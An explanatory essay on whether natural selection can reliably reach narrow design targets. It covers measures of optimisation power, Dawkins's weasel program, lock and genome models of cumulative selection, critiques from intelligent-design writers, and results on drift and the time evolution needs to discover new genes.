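# Can evolution and markets reliably find narrow targets?

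## What does it mean to hit a narrow target?

Natural selection and market exchange both produce intricate things without anyone planning the whole. Natural selection is the tendency of heritable traits to become more common when the organisms that carry them leave more offspring. Over billions of years, it has produced every animal alive. Market exchange connects people who mostly know their own trade and the prices they face. It produces ordinary pencils, for example, though no single person oversees the whole process of making one. Biologists, economists and computer scientists have studied, mostly separately, how such processes reach working designs and how long they take. A further question is whether these processes can reliably produce a design specified in advance.

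An animal and a pencil are both rare arrangements of matter. Shaking a box of atoms would almost certainly never produce a rabbit, and shaking graphite, wood and paint together would almost certainly never produce a pencil, even though a pencil is much simpler.

The *search space* is the set of all designs a process could in principle produce, such as all DNA strings of a certain length or all arrangements of a pencil's atoms. The *target* is the set of designs in that space that count as success, and it is *narrow* when it makes up a tiny share of the space. *Blind search* tries designs at random, without using the results of earlier trials. *Discovery time* is the expected number of trials or generations before a process first reaches the target.

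The target's share of the search space determines the expected time for blind search to find it. Thirty coins can land in 2^30 ways, a little over a billion. Someone who tosses all thirty each round until they get one particular sequence of heads and tails will need about a billion rounds on average.

How long other kinds of search take depends on more than the target's share of the search space. A *fitness landscape* assigns a reproductive rate (or, outside biology, some other score) to every design in that space. It is usually pictured as a terrain where similar designs are close together and height represents the score. Blind search takes equally long on any terrain if the target's share is the same, but a process that keeps improvements and builds on them may climb one terrain quickly and get stuck on another.

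That is why the rabbit in the box is no argument against evolution, though people have often used it as one. In his essay *Optimization* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, agrees that chance alone would never assemble the rabbit. But selection determines which chance mutations are retained, and complexity builds up from those. The narrowness of the target rules out only blind search as the explanation.

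### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky also proposed a way to put a number on narrowness, in the same essay and in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His term *optimisation process* covers anything that steers toward outcomes ranking high in some order of preference, whether or not a mind is involved. The recipe needs two ingredients, a preference ordering over the possible outcomes and a measure of how much of the space any group of outcomes takes up. Where the outcomes are finite in number, the measure can be a plain count. Find every outcome at least as good as the one the process achieved, add up their share of the space, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

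optimisation power = −log2 (share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and a process achieves the second best. Two of the eight, or one quarter, are at least that good, so the process has exerted 2 bits of optimization. Achieving the best outcome would have taken 3 bits. Each additional bit halves the target, so 20 bits correspond to about one outcome in a million.

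Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which he puts at very roughly 10^29 atoms. If you drew one random arrangement of those atoms every Planck interval (around 10^-43 seconds), many ages of the universe would pass before you got a wagon with wheels, let alone an engine. The target is small even among recognisable cars, since randomly rearranging only the air conditioner's parts would almost always leave it broken. The target also includes a few possible designs that are faster, safer or more economical than the Corolla. The Corolla is therefore far from the best possible car, but still an extremely improbable one. Nobody can calculate its actual number of bits, and Yudkowsky concedes that this is true of anything outside small, formal problems.

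The number of bits doesn't measure how hard the process had to work. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader objected that a climber who finds the top of a single hill seems less capable than one who finds the highest peak among many, even if the two summits are equally small shares of equally large maps. Yudkowsky replied that he was only adding up a measure. How hard a search is depends on who is searching, since a problem that defeats one method may be trivial for another. A sharper version of the objection, in *optimization power as divergence from default trajectories*, compares two programs that each output one string of N binary digits. One always prints zeros. The other prints a string that a scrambling function turns into zeros, and finding such a string takes an enormous calculation. Both narrow the possibilities by the same N bits. A large number of bits therefore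 implies a long search only when the search is blind.

A second gap is that the preference ordering can be chosen after the result is known. If you toss the thirty coins once, look at the result, and announce that this was the sequence you wanted, then by the formula you have exerted 30 bits of optimization. *Defining optimization*, a summary of the problem from the field of agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems), lists this among the cases that a good definition must handle, since anyone can call whatever a system did its target. Yudkowsky's answer is that a process should be said to have a goal only if stating what it prefers, and how powerful it is, shortens the description of what it does next. The thirty-coin goal fails this test because knowing it doesn't help predict the next toss. A simpler safeguard is to fix the target before the search runs, which makes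 it a *chosen target*.

### Systems that settle

Yudkowsky's formula scores a single outcome, whereas Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) looks at how a system behaves from many starting points. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move toward a small set of configurations (the target set) from anywhere in a much larger set (the basin of attraction), and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. A ball in a bowl fits this definition because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the rim and returns there if nudged. The definition doesn't require a mind, or a distinction between the part of the system that optimises and the part being optimised.

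A bottle cap drastically limits where the water inside can go, but hardly anyone would call it an optimiser. Flint's definition agrees, because water that starts outside the bottle does not get in, so the basin is no bigger than the target. *Defining optimization* accepts the ball in the bowl as an optimiser, though a dull one, and reports that no formal definition is generally accepted yet.

A single population evolving by natural selection in a slowly changing environment comes close to passing Flint's test. Its basin is a wide range of starting mixtures of genes, and its target set is the narrow band of mixtures around a nearby peak of the fitness landscape. If a hard winter happens to kill many of the best-adapted animals, selection tends to bring the mixture back into that band.

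For life on Earth as a whole, the basin could be every arrangement of matter on the planet that includes living things, and the target set could be every arrangement in which the kinds and numbers of living things stay roughly steady. Ecosystems tend somewhat toward this target, since a predator that hunts too well runs out of prey and its own numbers fall. But an enormous variety of communities would count as steady, so natural selection could pass this version of the test without producing any particular species, such as rabbits.

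Some populations do not settle even locally. Male side-blotched lizards come in three throat colours, each with its own way of competing for mates. Each colour does well against one of the others and badly against the third, so the most common colour keeps changing in a repeating cycle. Yudkowsky considers the same pattern among gene variants, where A displaces B, B displaces C and C displaces A, and says that we cannot interpret such a system as optimising while it is cycling. If we call the whole cycle the target set, "target" means little more than wherever the system ends up.

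### Is evolution an optimiser at all?

People who agree on all the biology still disagree about what evolution maximises, if anything. In *evolution is an observation not a process*, a dialogue on the web forum LessWrong, one speaker is sure that it maximises something and the other keeps asking what. If it is the number of individuals, then the world's 30 billion or more chickens outrank its 8 billion humans, and 20 quadrillion ants outrank both, although the ants belong to thousands of species. If it is the amount of genetic material, a heap of microscopic water fleas weighing as much as a person might outrank the person, since a water flea has about 25% more genes. If it is power over the environment, somebody has to identify the step at which mutation and inheritance favour power, and mitochondria are an awkward case because they succeeded by giving up independent life to work inside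 larger cells. The sceptic concludes that evolution is not tending toward anything, and that Darwin noticed a selection effect to which observers attribute purposes.

One commenter on the dialogue objected that evolution does optimise, but for an objective that slowly changes. Another distinguished natural selection from evolution as a whole, which also includes asteroid strikes and eruptions, and called selection as active a force as gravity. The dialogue's writer partly conceded, allowing that "gravity optimises for making stars out of hydrogen clouds" is a perfectly good way to predict what hydrogen clouds will do. *Evolution*, LessWrong's reference page on the subject, contradicts the dialogue by giving evolution a single clear criterion, relative reproductive fitness.

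Selection sorts rival variants within a population according to which leave more copies in the next generation. The sceptic's examples all rank species against each other across the planet, so the lack of a worldwide winner does not show that selection has no criterion. Yudkowsky makes a related point in *An Alien God*, where he denies that a single Evolution directs the whole process; genes that build a predator and genes that build its prey spread by the same rule and work against each other.

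The sceptic is right, though, that natural selection has no fixed target. It favours whatever leaves more copies than its rivals here and now. That criterion specifies no body plan, and the designs that satisfy it change as climates, predators and rivals change. Whether to call this optimisation is largely a choice of words, and the lack of a fixed target matters much more to someone who wants a particular design.

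### Narrow by what measure?

Every claim so far about tiny shares assumes some way of measuring the space, and the same target can be wide or narrow depending on which way that is. A standard puzzle in the philosophy of probability shows how easily this happens. A machine cuts cubes with edges of anything up to 2 centimetres, and the target is a cube with an edge of 1 centimetre or less. Nothing about the cubes changes from row to row:

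| How one describes the cubes | Full range | Target | Share | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of edge | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 | 1 |
| Area of face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 | 2 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 | 3 |

In biology, the narrowness of a target also depends on what we count. Proteins are chains of amino acids, of twenty standard kinds, and cells read each amino acid from a triplet of DNA letters. If we count amino acids, specifying the right one at a given position always takes about 4.3 bits. If we count the 64 possible triplets instead, it takes 6 bits for tryptophan, which has only one triplet, and about 3.4 for leucine, which has six.

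Stuart Armstrong raised the general worry in *How to measure optimisation power*. A one-in-a-million result is supposed to be one that would take a million random tries to equal, but it is unclear what counts as a random try. Ramana, Abram and colleagues ran into the same problem while studying how maximising expected value relates to succeeding in action, and found it even more puzzling. The natural way to measure the size of a set of outcomes is by its probability, but if a good optimiser nearly always lands in the set, the set is very probable and therefore not small. They add that switching to entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, does not help in continuous spaces, because the answer still depends on how one describes the space.

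Narrowness is always relative to a measure, so anyone who calls a target narrow has to state the measure. Yudkowsky measured his figure against the probabilities that would hold if no optimisation were going on, which deals with the puzzle about the successful optimiser. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) writes this into the definition as a default distribution, so the bits express how likely an outcome at least this good would have been by default. One reader of that post objected that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the default must already contain the facts about what is easy where, and finding the right default is most of the problem.

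Choosing a measure is easier for designs than for tacos, because blind search supplies a default once someone specifies how the random trials are generated. Mutations alter DNA, so counting triplets comes closer to what random mutation would produce than counting amino acids. Some conclusions also hold under any measure. Every outcome at least as good as a fine car is also at least as good as a poor one, so the fine car never scores fewer bits. And only a measure that favoured cars from the outset would make a Corolla probable, so it can be safe to call a target narrow even when it isn't safe to say that it is worth 300 bits.

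### Some target, the same target, a chosen target

Suppose a mountain range has thousands of small hollows that together cover a millionth of its area. Someone releases a ball on a slope, and it rolls to rest in one of the hollows. Three questions about the ball are easy to confuse.

*Does the process hit some narrow target?* It does, nearly every time, and the feat is worth 20 bits.

Whether a ball rolls into the same hollow each time depends on the terrain. If there are thousands of hollows, a ball released from the next ridge will probably end up in a different one.

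*Can it hit one chosen in advance?* Suppose a surveyor marks one hollow before anyone releases the ball. The ball will reach it if the hollow happens to lie below the starting point, or if someone chooses the starting point or digs a channel to guide the ball there. In a search that keeps some designs and discards others, the counterpart of the channel is a *link to the goal*, meaning that what the process keeps depends at all on whether it serves that goal. A short proof shows that without such a link, a search does no better than guessing, averaged over all the targets someone might have chosen.

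A process is *reliable* if it reaches the target with high probability, from most starting points, within a stated time. The animals now alive are ample evidence that natural selection hits narrow targets, but they don't show whether rabbits would evolve again if life on Earth started over, or whether someone who wanted rabbits at the start could have counted on getting them.

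## How does keeping partial successes shorten the search?

Whether anyone could have counted on rabbits depends partly on how long the search for them would take. Blind search gives the baseline. Suppose each trial has a chance p of landing in the target, where p is the target's share of the search space, and call the expected number of trials T. The searcher always spends one trial. With probability 1 − p it fails and is back where it started, with T trials still to expect. So

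T = 1 + (1 − p)T, which gives T = 1/p.

If the target is one word of L letters from an alphabet of K, it makes up 1/K^L of the space, and finding it takes K^L trials on average. A particular five-letter word in the 26-letter alphabet takes about 12 million trials. Accepting a second word as well halves that to 6 million. A single six-letter word takes 26 times as long as a single five-letter word, about 309 million trials, so the target would need 26 times as many words to offset each extra letter.

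Adding searchers doesn't help much either. If N of them guess at once, the time falls to K^L/N. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, calculates that a billion guesses are enough to find a word of about six letters, and that a billion searchers making a billion guesses each can expect to find one of about twelve. He uses this to argue against the idea that Earth's self-regulating climate was a lucky accident, bound to happen somewhere among so many planets. By the same formula, a trillion planets making one guess each can expect to find a word of only about eight letters.

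### The weasel and the combination lock

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins used a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, to show how keeping partial successes shortens a search. The line has 28 characters, counting the spaces. A monkey typing at random on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar would need about 10^40 attempts to produce it.

Dawkins's program starts with 28 random characters and copies them repeatedly, with occasional random errors. It compares each copy with the line from *Hamlet* and makes the closest one, however poor the match, the parent of the next generation. In the run he printed, the full line appeared in generation 43. The program uses *cumulative selection*, which keeps the partial successes that random variation produces and builds on them.

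Arthur reduces the program to a problem he can solve on paper. His version is a combination lock with 23 wheels, one for each letter of the phrase (he leaves out the spaces). Each wheel shows one of 26 letters, and someone tries one combination a second. If every wheel spins every time, finding the phrase takes 26^23 seconds on average, or about 10^25 years. That is roughly a quadrillion times the age of the universe.

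Now suppose a wheel locks when it shows the right letter and every wheel to its left has locked. The first wheel takes 26 trials on average. Each later wheel adds an average of 25, because the spin that locked its neighbour also gave it a chance to come up right. The total is 26 + 22 × 25 = 576 seconds, a little under ten minutes. Arthur's general formula is L/p − (L − 1), where p is now the chance that a single wheel comes up right in one trial.

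The search is faster still if the wheels can lock in any order. When d wheels are still spinning, the wait for the next one to lock is about 1/(dp) trials, so it is about a second at the start and 26 seconds for the last wheel. Adding up the waits gives

(1/p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/L) ≈ (ln L + 0.577)/p,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the lock, this comes to about 97 seconds, or a minute and a half, and more than a quarter of that goes on the last wheel. Doubling the length of the phrase would roughly double the time for the ordered lock, but would add only 18 seconds to this one.

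Arthur explains why order might matter with a word puzzle that turns HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. If the intermediate steps can be any string of letters, four changes are enough: HEAD, TEAD, TAAD, TAID, TAIL. But every ancestor of a living animal had to be alive, so a fairer version allows only real words. One route then takes five changes: HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. The change from TEAL to TELL doesn't put any letter in its final place, so a program that rewarded only resemblance to TAIL would not favour it. For some pairs of words there may be no route at all. The ordered lock, with exactly one path to the target, represents the worst case in which a route still exists. Arthur expects most real cases to fall between his two locks.

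### The slowest of 20,000 genes

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, had already applied the any-order version to whole genomes. Each letter stands for a gene, and the right letter is a version of that gene that does better than the current one. They were answering the argument that all L genes would have to improve in the same round, which would take K^L rounds. They replied that a population with a better gene for the eye keeps it when a better gene for the liver appears.

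In their model, each round consists of guessing every letter that is still wrong. The chance that a particular letter is still wrong after r rounds is (1 − 1/K)^r. The letters are independent, so the chance that all L are right by then is

[1 − (1 − 1/K)^r]^L.

The number of rounds one letter needs is a *geometric* waiting time, the number of tries up to and including the first success. The whole word is finished when its slowest letter is, so the total is the largest of L geometric waiting times. To get its mean, add up the chance that the word is still unfinished after r rounds, for r = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

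mean = Σ (1 − [1 − (1 − 1/K)^r]^L).

We can estimate the number of rounds without working out the exact sum. After r rounds, about L(1 − 1/K)^r letters are still wrong. That number falls to one when r = ln L / ln(K/(K − 1)), which is close to K ln L for a large alphabet. The search time therefore grows with the logarithm of L, instead of exponentially as K^L.

In the preprint's example, the target is a word of L = 20,000 letters, with K = 40 possible letters at each position. A search that keeps correct letters needs about 390 rounds if only the leading term is used, or about 414 by the preprint's fuller formula. A blind search would have 40^20,000 possible words to try, which is about 10^32,041 (the preprint prints 10^34,040).

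The 40 comes from a rough estimate for humans. Wilf and Ewens assume each newborn carries about five new mutations in genes or the stretches of DNA that regulate them. A million births a year then give 5 million such mutations, or 250 for each of 20,000 genes. If one in 10,000 is an improvement, a given gene has about a 1 in 40 chance of improving in a year. The model doesn't show that a species could overhaul its genome in 390 years, because it treats an improvement as permanent as soon as it appears. Wilf and Ewens acknowledge that chance eliminates many favourable mutations before they spread.

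### Keeping gains without a lock

Peliti (2019), in *Evolution and Probability*, shows how a slight difference in reproduction can have much the same effect as locking a good gene in place, which nothing in nature does. He imagines a path with 1,000 forks, each with one correct branch. Someone choosing blindly would get every fork right about once in 10^300 attempts.

Peliti sends in a population instead, and gives those on the correct branch 2% more offspring in each generation. Half the population takes the correct branch at the first fork. After 100 generations, its descendants make up 88% of the population. The population then moves on to the next fork for another 100 generations. By the end, after 100,000 generations, 88% of the population descends from ancestors that chose correctly every time.

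These figures are averages. In a population of a hundred, the number Peliti starts with, the correct branch would sometimes die out by chance, so the scheme needs a larger population to work reliably. It also works only if every correct choice brings an immediate advantage.

Arthur sets three conditions for cumulative selection: features vary at random, some states last longer than others, and each state resembles the ones just before it. The lock meets all three even though there is only one lock and it never reproduces. Blind search fails the third condition, and a stack of increasingly fine sieves fails the first. If you pour gravel into the sieves, only the smallest stones reach the bottom. This resembles selection in stages, but no stone changes on the way down, so the sieves can only deliver stones that were already in the gravel.

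The third condition sets a limit on how often gains can slip away. Suppose that in the any-order lock, each locked wheel has a chance ν of spinning again in any trial. A wrong wheel comes right with probability 1/26 per trial, and a right one goes wrong with probability ν × 25/26. In the long run these flows balance, and each wheel is right for a fraction 1/(1 + 25ν) of the time. The chance that all 23 are right at once is that fraction to the 23rd power:

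| Chance that a locked wheel spins again | Each wheel is right | The whole phrase is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 550 | 96% of the time | 36% of the time |
| 1 in 100 | 80% of the time | about 1 trial in 170 |
| 1 in 10 | 29% of the time | about 1 trial in 3 trillion |

At one trial a second, 3 trillion trials take about 100,000 years. Arthur puts the *error threshold*, the rate of loss above which the search stops being cumulative, at 1/((K − 1)(L − 1)), which for this lock is 1 in 550, or about 0.0018. The table shows no sharp change just above it. But the threshold falls as the phrase gets longer, so a loss rate that is workable with 23 wheels may be far too high with more. With 230 wheels and a 1 in 100 chance of slipping, the whole phrase would be right in about one trial in 10^22.

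For the ordered lock, Arthur gets a looser threshold of about 0.043, but that is only an upper limit. At that rate, a finished phrase would lose at least one letter in about six out of ten trials, and recovering a single letter takes around 26 trials.

Dawkins's program doesn't lock correct letters in place either. It still works because it makes many copies in each generation, and usually at least one of them keeps the correct letters its parent had.

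### Chaitin's evolving programs

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin built a model of evolution in which organisms can always improve, whereas a lock has a finished state. His organisms are computer programs because, he writes in an essay for Inference, the random evolution of DNA is too messy to treat mathematically.

*On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (Martin-Delgado, 2011) describes a version of the model in which each organism carries an estimate of Ω, the probability that a program written by tossing coins will eventually stop running. Ω lies between 0 and 1, and no program can compute all of its digits, so there is always a better estimate to find. Mutation number k adds 1/2^k to the current estimate. The mutant replaces its parent if the new estimate is still below Ω; otherwise the parent survives.

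Chaitin compares three ways of reaching an organism that has N binary digits of Ω right:

- *Exhaustive search* tries every possible organism without using earlier results, and takes about 2^N trials.
- *Planned search*, which Chaitin calls intelligent design, applies the mutations in the best order. It adds a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and each trial settles one digit, so it takes about N trials.
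- *Cumulative search* draws mutations at random and keeps the ones that help. It takes between N^2 and N^3 trials.

Ignoring constant factors, finding a 100-digit target would take about 10^30 trials by exhaustive search, 100 by planning, and between 10,000 and a million by cumulative search. Cumulative search by random mutation is much slower than planning here, but its number of trials grows polynomially (as a fixed power of the number of digits), whereas exhaustive search grows exponentially.

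Chaitin's model adds to the lock example a proof that cumulative search can stay fast even when the target keeps moving further away. Its results are not estimates for living things, however. Checking whether a mutant has overshot Ω requires an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Chaitin's mutations are also far more powerful than biological ones. A single mutation can flip every digit of a program at once, and the model treats this as no more complicated than flipping one.

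### Do these models give away the answer?

The most common objection is that all these searches receive feedback about which letters are right. *Time and Information in Evolution* (2012), by Ewert, Dembski and colleagues, who write in support of intelligent design, compares Wilf and Ewens's model to the game show *Wheel of Fortune* because an oracle announces which letters are correct after each round and the player keeps them. Natural selection acts only on how well an organism does now and has no finished phrase for comparison.

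They also alternate letters from the phrase "all the world is a stage" and the weasel line it is supposed to evolve into. The result, which begins "mlt ihk", is gibberish, but Wilf and Ewens's scoring would put its fitness halfway between those of the two phrases.

Dawkins had raised part of this objection himself. He warned that his program is misleading because it scores each copy by its resemblance to a distant target, and evolution has no such target. The program reaches a phrase chosen in advance only because Dawkins put that phrase into the scoring.

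Arthur replies that the model works backwards from something complicated that already exists, such as an eye, to test whether random variation could plausibly have produced it in the time available. The phrase stands for the top of a single peak in a fitness landscape. He says that accepting any sensible English phrase would be more realistic but much harder to analyse. Wilf and Ewens likewise say that no mathematical model can describe evolution precisely. They aimed to show that the all-at-once model is the wrong one for judging whether there was enough time, and they do. They don't establish the larger claim in their title, and Ewert and colleagues are right that the paper never converts rounds into an actual length of time.

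The charge of foresight doesn't quite fit Wilf and Ewens's model, though, because they define a right letter as a gene that does better than the current one. Such a gene could spread because of what it does now, with no reference to the finished genome. The model does need each improvement to remain an improvement whatever happens at the other 19,999 genes. It therefore leaves out *epistasis*, in which the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present.

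The critics also point out that even a strongly beneficial human mutation has at most about a 1% chance of spreading through the population, but this matters less than their previous complaint. If the chance is 1% for every gene, the probability of a lasting improvement in each round falls from 1 in 40 to 1 in 4,000. The search then takes a hundred times longer, about 40,000 rounds instead of 390, but its length still grows only with the logarithm of the number of genes.

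Epistasis can slow the search far more. Ewert and colleagues analyze a variant in which letters count only in complete words of W letters, so W changes have to be right together before any of them helps. The search then takes about K^W ln(L/W) rounds. With the same 20,000 letters and K = 40, that is about 15,000 rounds for two-letter words, over half a million for three, and about 850 million for five. The number of rounds again grows exponentially, but the exponent is W, which doesn't depend on the length of the genome.

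### What the landscape has to be like

Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, answer a related paper by three of the same critics and argue that differences in fitness alone are enough to beat blind search. They imagine a bug with a stretch of DNA 1,000 bases long. Each generation, it compares its sequence with the 3,000 that differ by a single base and moves to the fittest. One such move is about 3,001 times as likely as one random draw to reach the single best sequence. In English's simulations on the roughest kind of landscape, where each sequence's fitness is unrelated to its neighbours', the bug typically ended up fitter than 99.98% of all sequences.

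This comparison overstates how well the bug has done. One move involves inspecting 3,001 sequences, and if neighbouring designs have unrelated fitnesses, drawing 3,001 sequences at random would give practically the same chance of finding the best one. Beating 99.98% of sequences also amounts to only about 12 bits of optimisation, whereas singling out one sequence of 1,000 bases would take 2,000 bits.

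On the roughest landscape, changing one base is as disruptive as changing all 1,000. Felsenstein and English's stronger point is that real landscapes are smoother. They attribute this to ordinary physics, in which distant parts interact only weakly. An earlier post on the same blog, *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009), allows for the sake of argument that a designer might have arranged for landscapes to be smooth, but natural selection would still produce the individual organisms. Where a helpful landscape comes from is a separate question, and it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to reach a chosen goal.

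Each of the search times above goes with its own assumption about the landscape:

| Search | Smallest gain it keeps | Landscape | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | Makes no difference | K^L |
| Lock, fixed order | The next letter in line | One narrow path that rises all the way | About KL |
| Lock, any order | Any right letter | One smooth peak, uphill from everywhere | About K ln L |
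| Words of W letters | A complete word | Steps that each take W changes at once | About K^W ln(L/W) |
| Chaitin's programs | Any better estimate | A slope that never reaches a top | Between N^2 and N^3 |

The search takes exponential time again under the assumptions of *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), which surrounds each peak with wide, flat ground that has no *stepping stones*. These are intermediate designs that selection favours and that lie a small change away from something better. In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Wilke (2014) complains that such papers amount to saying that evolution succeeds on landscapes where evolution can succeed. He argues that a mathematician can build a model with almost any search time, and that only evidence from real organisms can show which one applies. For Wilke, the main open problem is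 to map how genes give rise to traits, and especially to find out how many genetic changes separate one successful design from another.

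## When can selection not reach a target in the time available?

In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, the paper Wilke criticised, Krishnendu Chatterjee and three colleagues asked how long evolution takes to discover a function that no existing gene performs, and how that time depends on the length of the gene needed. An average gene has about 1,000 DNA letters in bacteria and about 3,000 in humans. If the time grows exponentially with length, Earth may not be old enough for evolution to have found genes this long.

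In the basic model, mutations are so rare that each one either spreads through the whole population or dies out before the next appears. The population therefore has one sequence at a time, which changes by one letter at a time. The fitness landscape has one broad peak, centred on a particular sequence of L letters. This peak is the target, and it includes every sequence that differs from the centre in at most a fraction c of its positions. Outside the target, all sequences reproduce equally well, so the population *drifts*, meaning that chance alone determines which mutations spread.

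### Why drift leads away from the peak

Suppose the population's sequence differs from the centre at i of its L positions. Each position can change to any of three other letters, so there are 3L possible mutations. Of these, i correct a wrong letter, 2i replace one wrong letter with another, and 3(L − i) replace a right letter with a wrong one. Steps towards and away from the centre are equally likely when i = 3(L − i), that is, when three quarters of the positions are wrong. When fewer are wrong, drift moves the population back out. With 500 of 1,000 letters wrong, for example, 500 mutations lead towards the centre and 1,500 lead away from it.

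Chatterjee and his colleagues prove that the expected discovery time is exponential in L if c is below three quarters and polynomial if it is three quarters or more. They also calculated the number of steps for particular cases, extrapolating from shorter sequences to get the figures for 1,000 letters:

| Share of letters that may be wrong | 100 letters | 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 10^18 | 6 × 10^170 |
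| One half | 74 million | 10^65 |
| Three quarters | 183 | 2,666 |

If every generation counts as a step, bacteria have had at most about 10^14 steps since life began. The target that allows half of 1,000 letters to be wrong contains roughly 10^538 sequences, but only about one in 10^64 of all possible sequences. Drift takes slightly longer to find it than drawing whole sequences at random would.

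The sharp threshold is less surprising given that a random sequence has about three quarters of its letters wrong. A target that allows that many errors contains about half of all sequences, so it isn't narrow. The theorem rules out finding a narrow target in a long sequence by drift alone.

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, in *Detailed proofs for "The time scale of evolutionary innovation"*, also consider a fitness peak with slopes. In a population of 1,000, with a slope that covers the whole space and a 1% fitness gain for each correct letter, even a target that allows only one wrong letter in 1,000 meets their condition for polynomial time. But if selection favours correct letters only once half of them are right, the search again takes about 10^65 steps, almost all of them before the population reaches the foot of the slope.

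### More searchers and more targets

Many populations searching at once do not solve the problem if they all start far from the peak. Chatterjee and his colleagues imagine 10^24 independent populations of a million bacteria each, about as many cells as there are on Earth. Over 10^14 generations, the populations go through 10^38 generations in total. If a single population is expected to take 10^65 generations to reach the target, the chance that even one succeeds is less than 10^-26.

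Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, doesn't help enough either. It shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to L, which makes little difference when the search time grows exponentially.

Nor do extra targets, if they are scattered at random. With m target centres, each surrounded by a peak or slope of width c, the expected time is at least

exp(2(3/4 − c)^2 L) / m.

For 1,000 letters and c = 1/2, the numerator is about 2 × 10^54. Even with a trillion trillion centres, the search would take at least 10^30 steps. The formula holds because a drifting sequence loses nearly all resemblance to its starting point within roughly L log L steps. After that, each step has about the same chance of success as a fresh random draw, and random sequences are almost never close to any of the centres.

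The bound no longer applies if targets cluster, because a population that has found one of them is already close to others.

### Starting nearby, again and again

A population that starts close to a target can still drift away from it. Suppose the target allows half of 1,000 letters to be wrong and the population starts with 501 wrong, one step outside. About three steps lead away for every one that leads in, so the population has roughly a one in three chance of getting in before it drifts far away. If it drifts away, it ends up among typical sequences and needs about 10^65 steps to return. The average search time is therefore still astronomical, even though about a third of the searches finish almost at once.

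Chatterjee and his colleagues propose a solution in which failed searches are abandoned and new ones keep starting, which they call a *regeneration process*. Cells sometimes duplicate a gene by accident. One copy can keep doing the old job while the other is free to mutate. If the old gene is k mutations from a useful new one, each duplication starts another search close to the target.

Each mutation has at least a 1/(4L) chance of moving closer to the target, so the chance of k correct steps in a row is at least 1/(4L)^k. After L(4L)^k attempts, the probability that all have failed is at most e^(−L). For fixed k, this number of attempts grows polynomially with L, even without selection. Most individual searches still move away from the target, and each would take exponential expected time to reach it if left to run.

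For 1,000 letters and k = 2, the formula gives 16 billion attempts. For k = 10, it gives about 10^39, so polynomial time can still be far too long. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge this and expect selection, and perhaps recombination, to speed up the process. They also suggest a laboratory test in which researchers disable a known gene with k mutations and count how many separate attempts it takes to recover the function.

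The time it takes for a specific DNA sequence to evolve can depend heavily on whether a near match already exists. Durrett and Schmidt's *Waiting for regulatory sequences to appear* calculates the wait in a human population for a particular eight-letter sequence of the kind that proteins bind to when they switch genes on or off. The average wait is 375,000 years if a stretch matching seven of the eight letters is already present, and 650 million years if not.

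The regeneration process therefore explains how evolution can solve a problem similar to one it has already solved, but it doesn't show how far apart useful genes usually are. Pavlogiannis (2014), in *Time scales of evolutionary trajectories w.r.t sequence length*, notes another way to shorten the search. The sequence can consist of many short parts that evolve independently and stay fixed once they are right, like the short words in Ewert and colleagues' variant. A five-letter part of a gene has only 1,024 possible spellings.

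### How common are working designs?

Even blind search will find a working sequence if enough of them exist. In 1993, the biochemists Bartel and Szostak isolated a new ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction, from a pool of about 10^15 random sequences. Chatterjee and his colleagues accept that chance can find functions this common but doubt that it works for long sequences. A pool of 10^15 contains, on average, only about one copy of a particular 25-letter string, so a search of that size can find a function that depends on 25 exact letters but not one that depends on 100.

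RNA also shows that flat ground need not be as empty as the broad-peak model assumes. An RNA chain folds into a shape, and many sequences fold into the same shape. A *neutral network* is a set of sequences that share a shape and are connected by single-letter changes. A population can drift across such a network without losing its current shape, and along the way it comes within one mutation of many other shapes.

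*Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews what theorists know about these networks. A few shapes account for a large share of sequences, and most shapes are rare. Most shapes lie within a few mutations of any given sequence. In one study it cites, researchers chose a target shape at random, gave it the highest fitness, and assigned fitness to the other shapes at random. The way sequences mapped onto shapes still made the targets easier to reach, even though the fitness values did not lead toward them.

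This helps evolution find some working shape more than it helps it find a particular one. In simulations, populations discovered common shapes orders of magnitude faster than rare ones. In another model, which used RNA only 12 letters long, a common shape could take over the population even when a rarer, fitter one was accessible. Srivastava and colleagues also describe evidence that natural RNAs tend to have abundant shapes. Evolution could miss a rare target shape that selection would have favoured, because a common and nearly as useful shape arrived first.

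### Climbing without arriving

A population can also run out of time on a landscape that rises all the way to a single peak. Imagine an organism with three genes, each of which is either off (0) or on (1), and suppose fitness increases in this order:

000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100.

Each change flips one gene and improves fitness. Flipping the first gene alone would turn the first design into the last. But a population that always takes the smallest available improvement goes through all eight designs, turning the third gene on, off, on and off again. The same pattern with 60 genes would take about 10^18 steps. The detour is possible because of *sign epistasis*, in which other genes can turn a helpful mutation into a harmful one.

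In this example, a population that took the largest improvement would reach the peak at once, but on harder landscapes that strategy fails too. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) distinguishes easy landscapes, where populations reach a local peak in a moderate number of steps, from hard ones, where they cannot. On one hard landscape with 120 genes and a single peak, a population that spread one new mutation every second would need more time to reach it than has passed since the Big Bang.

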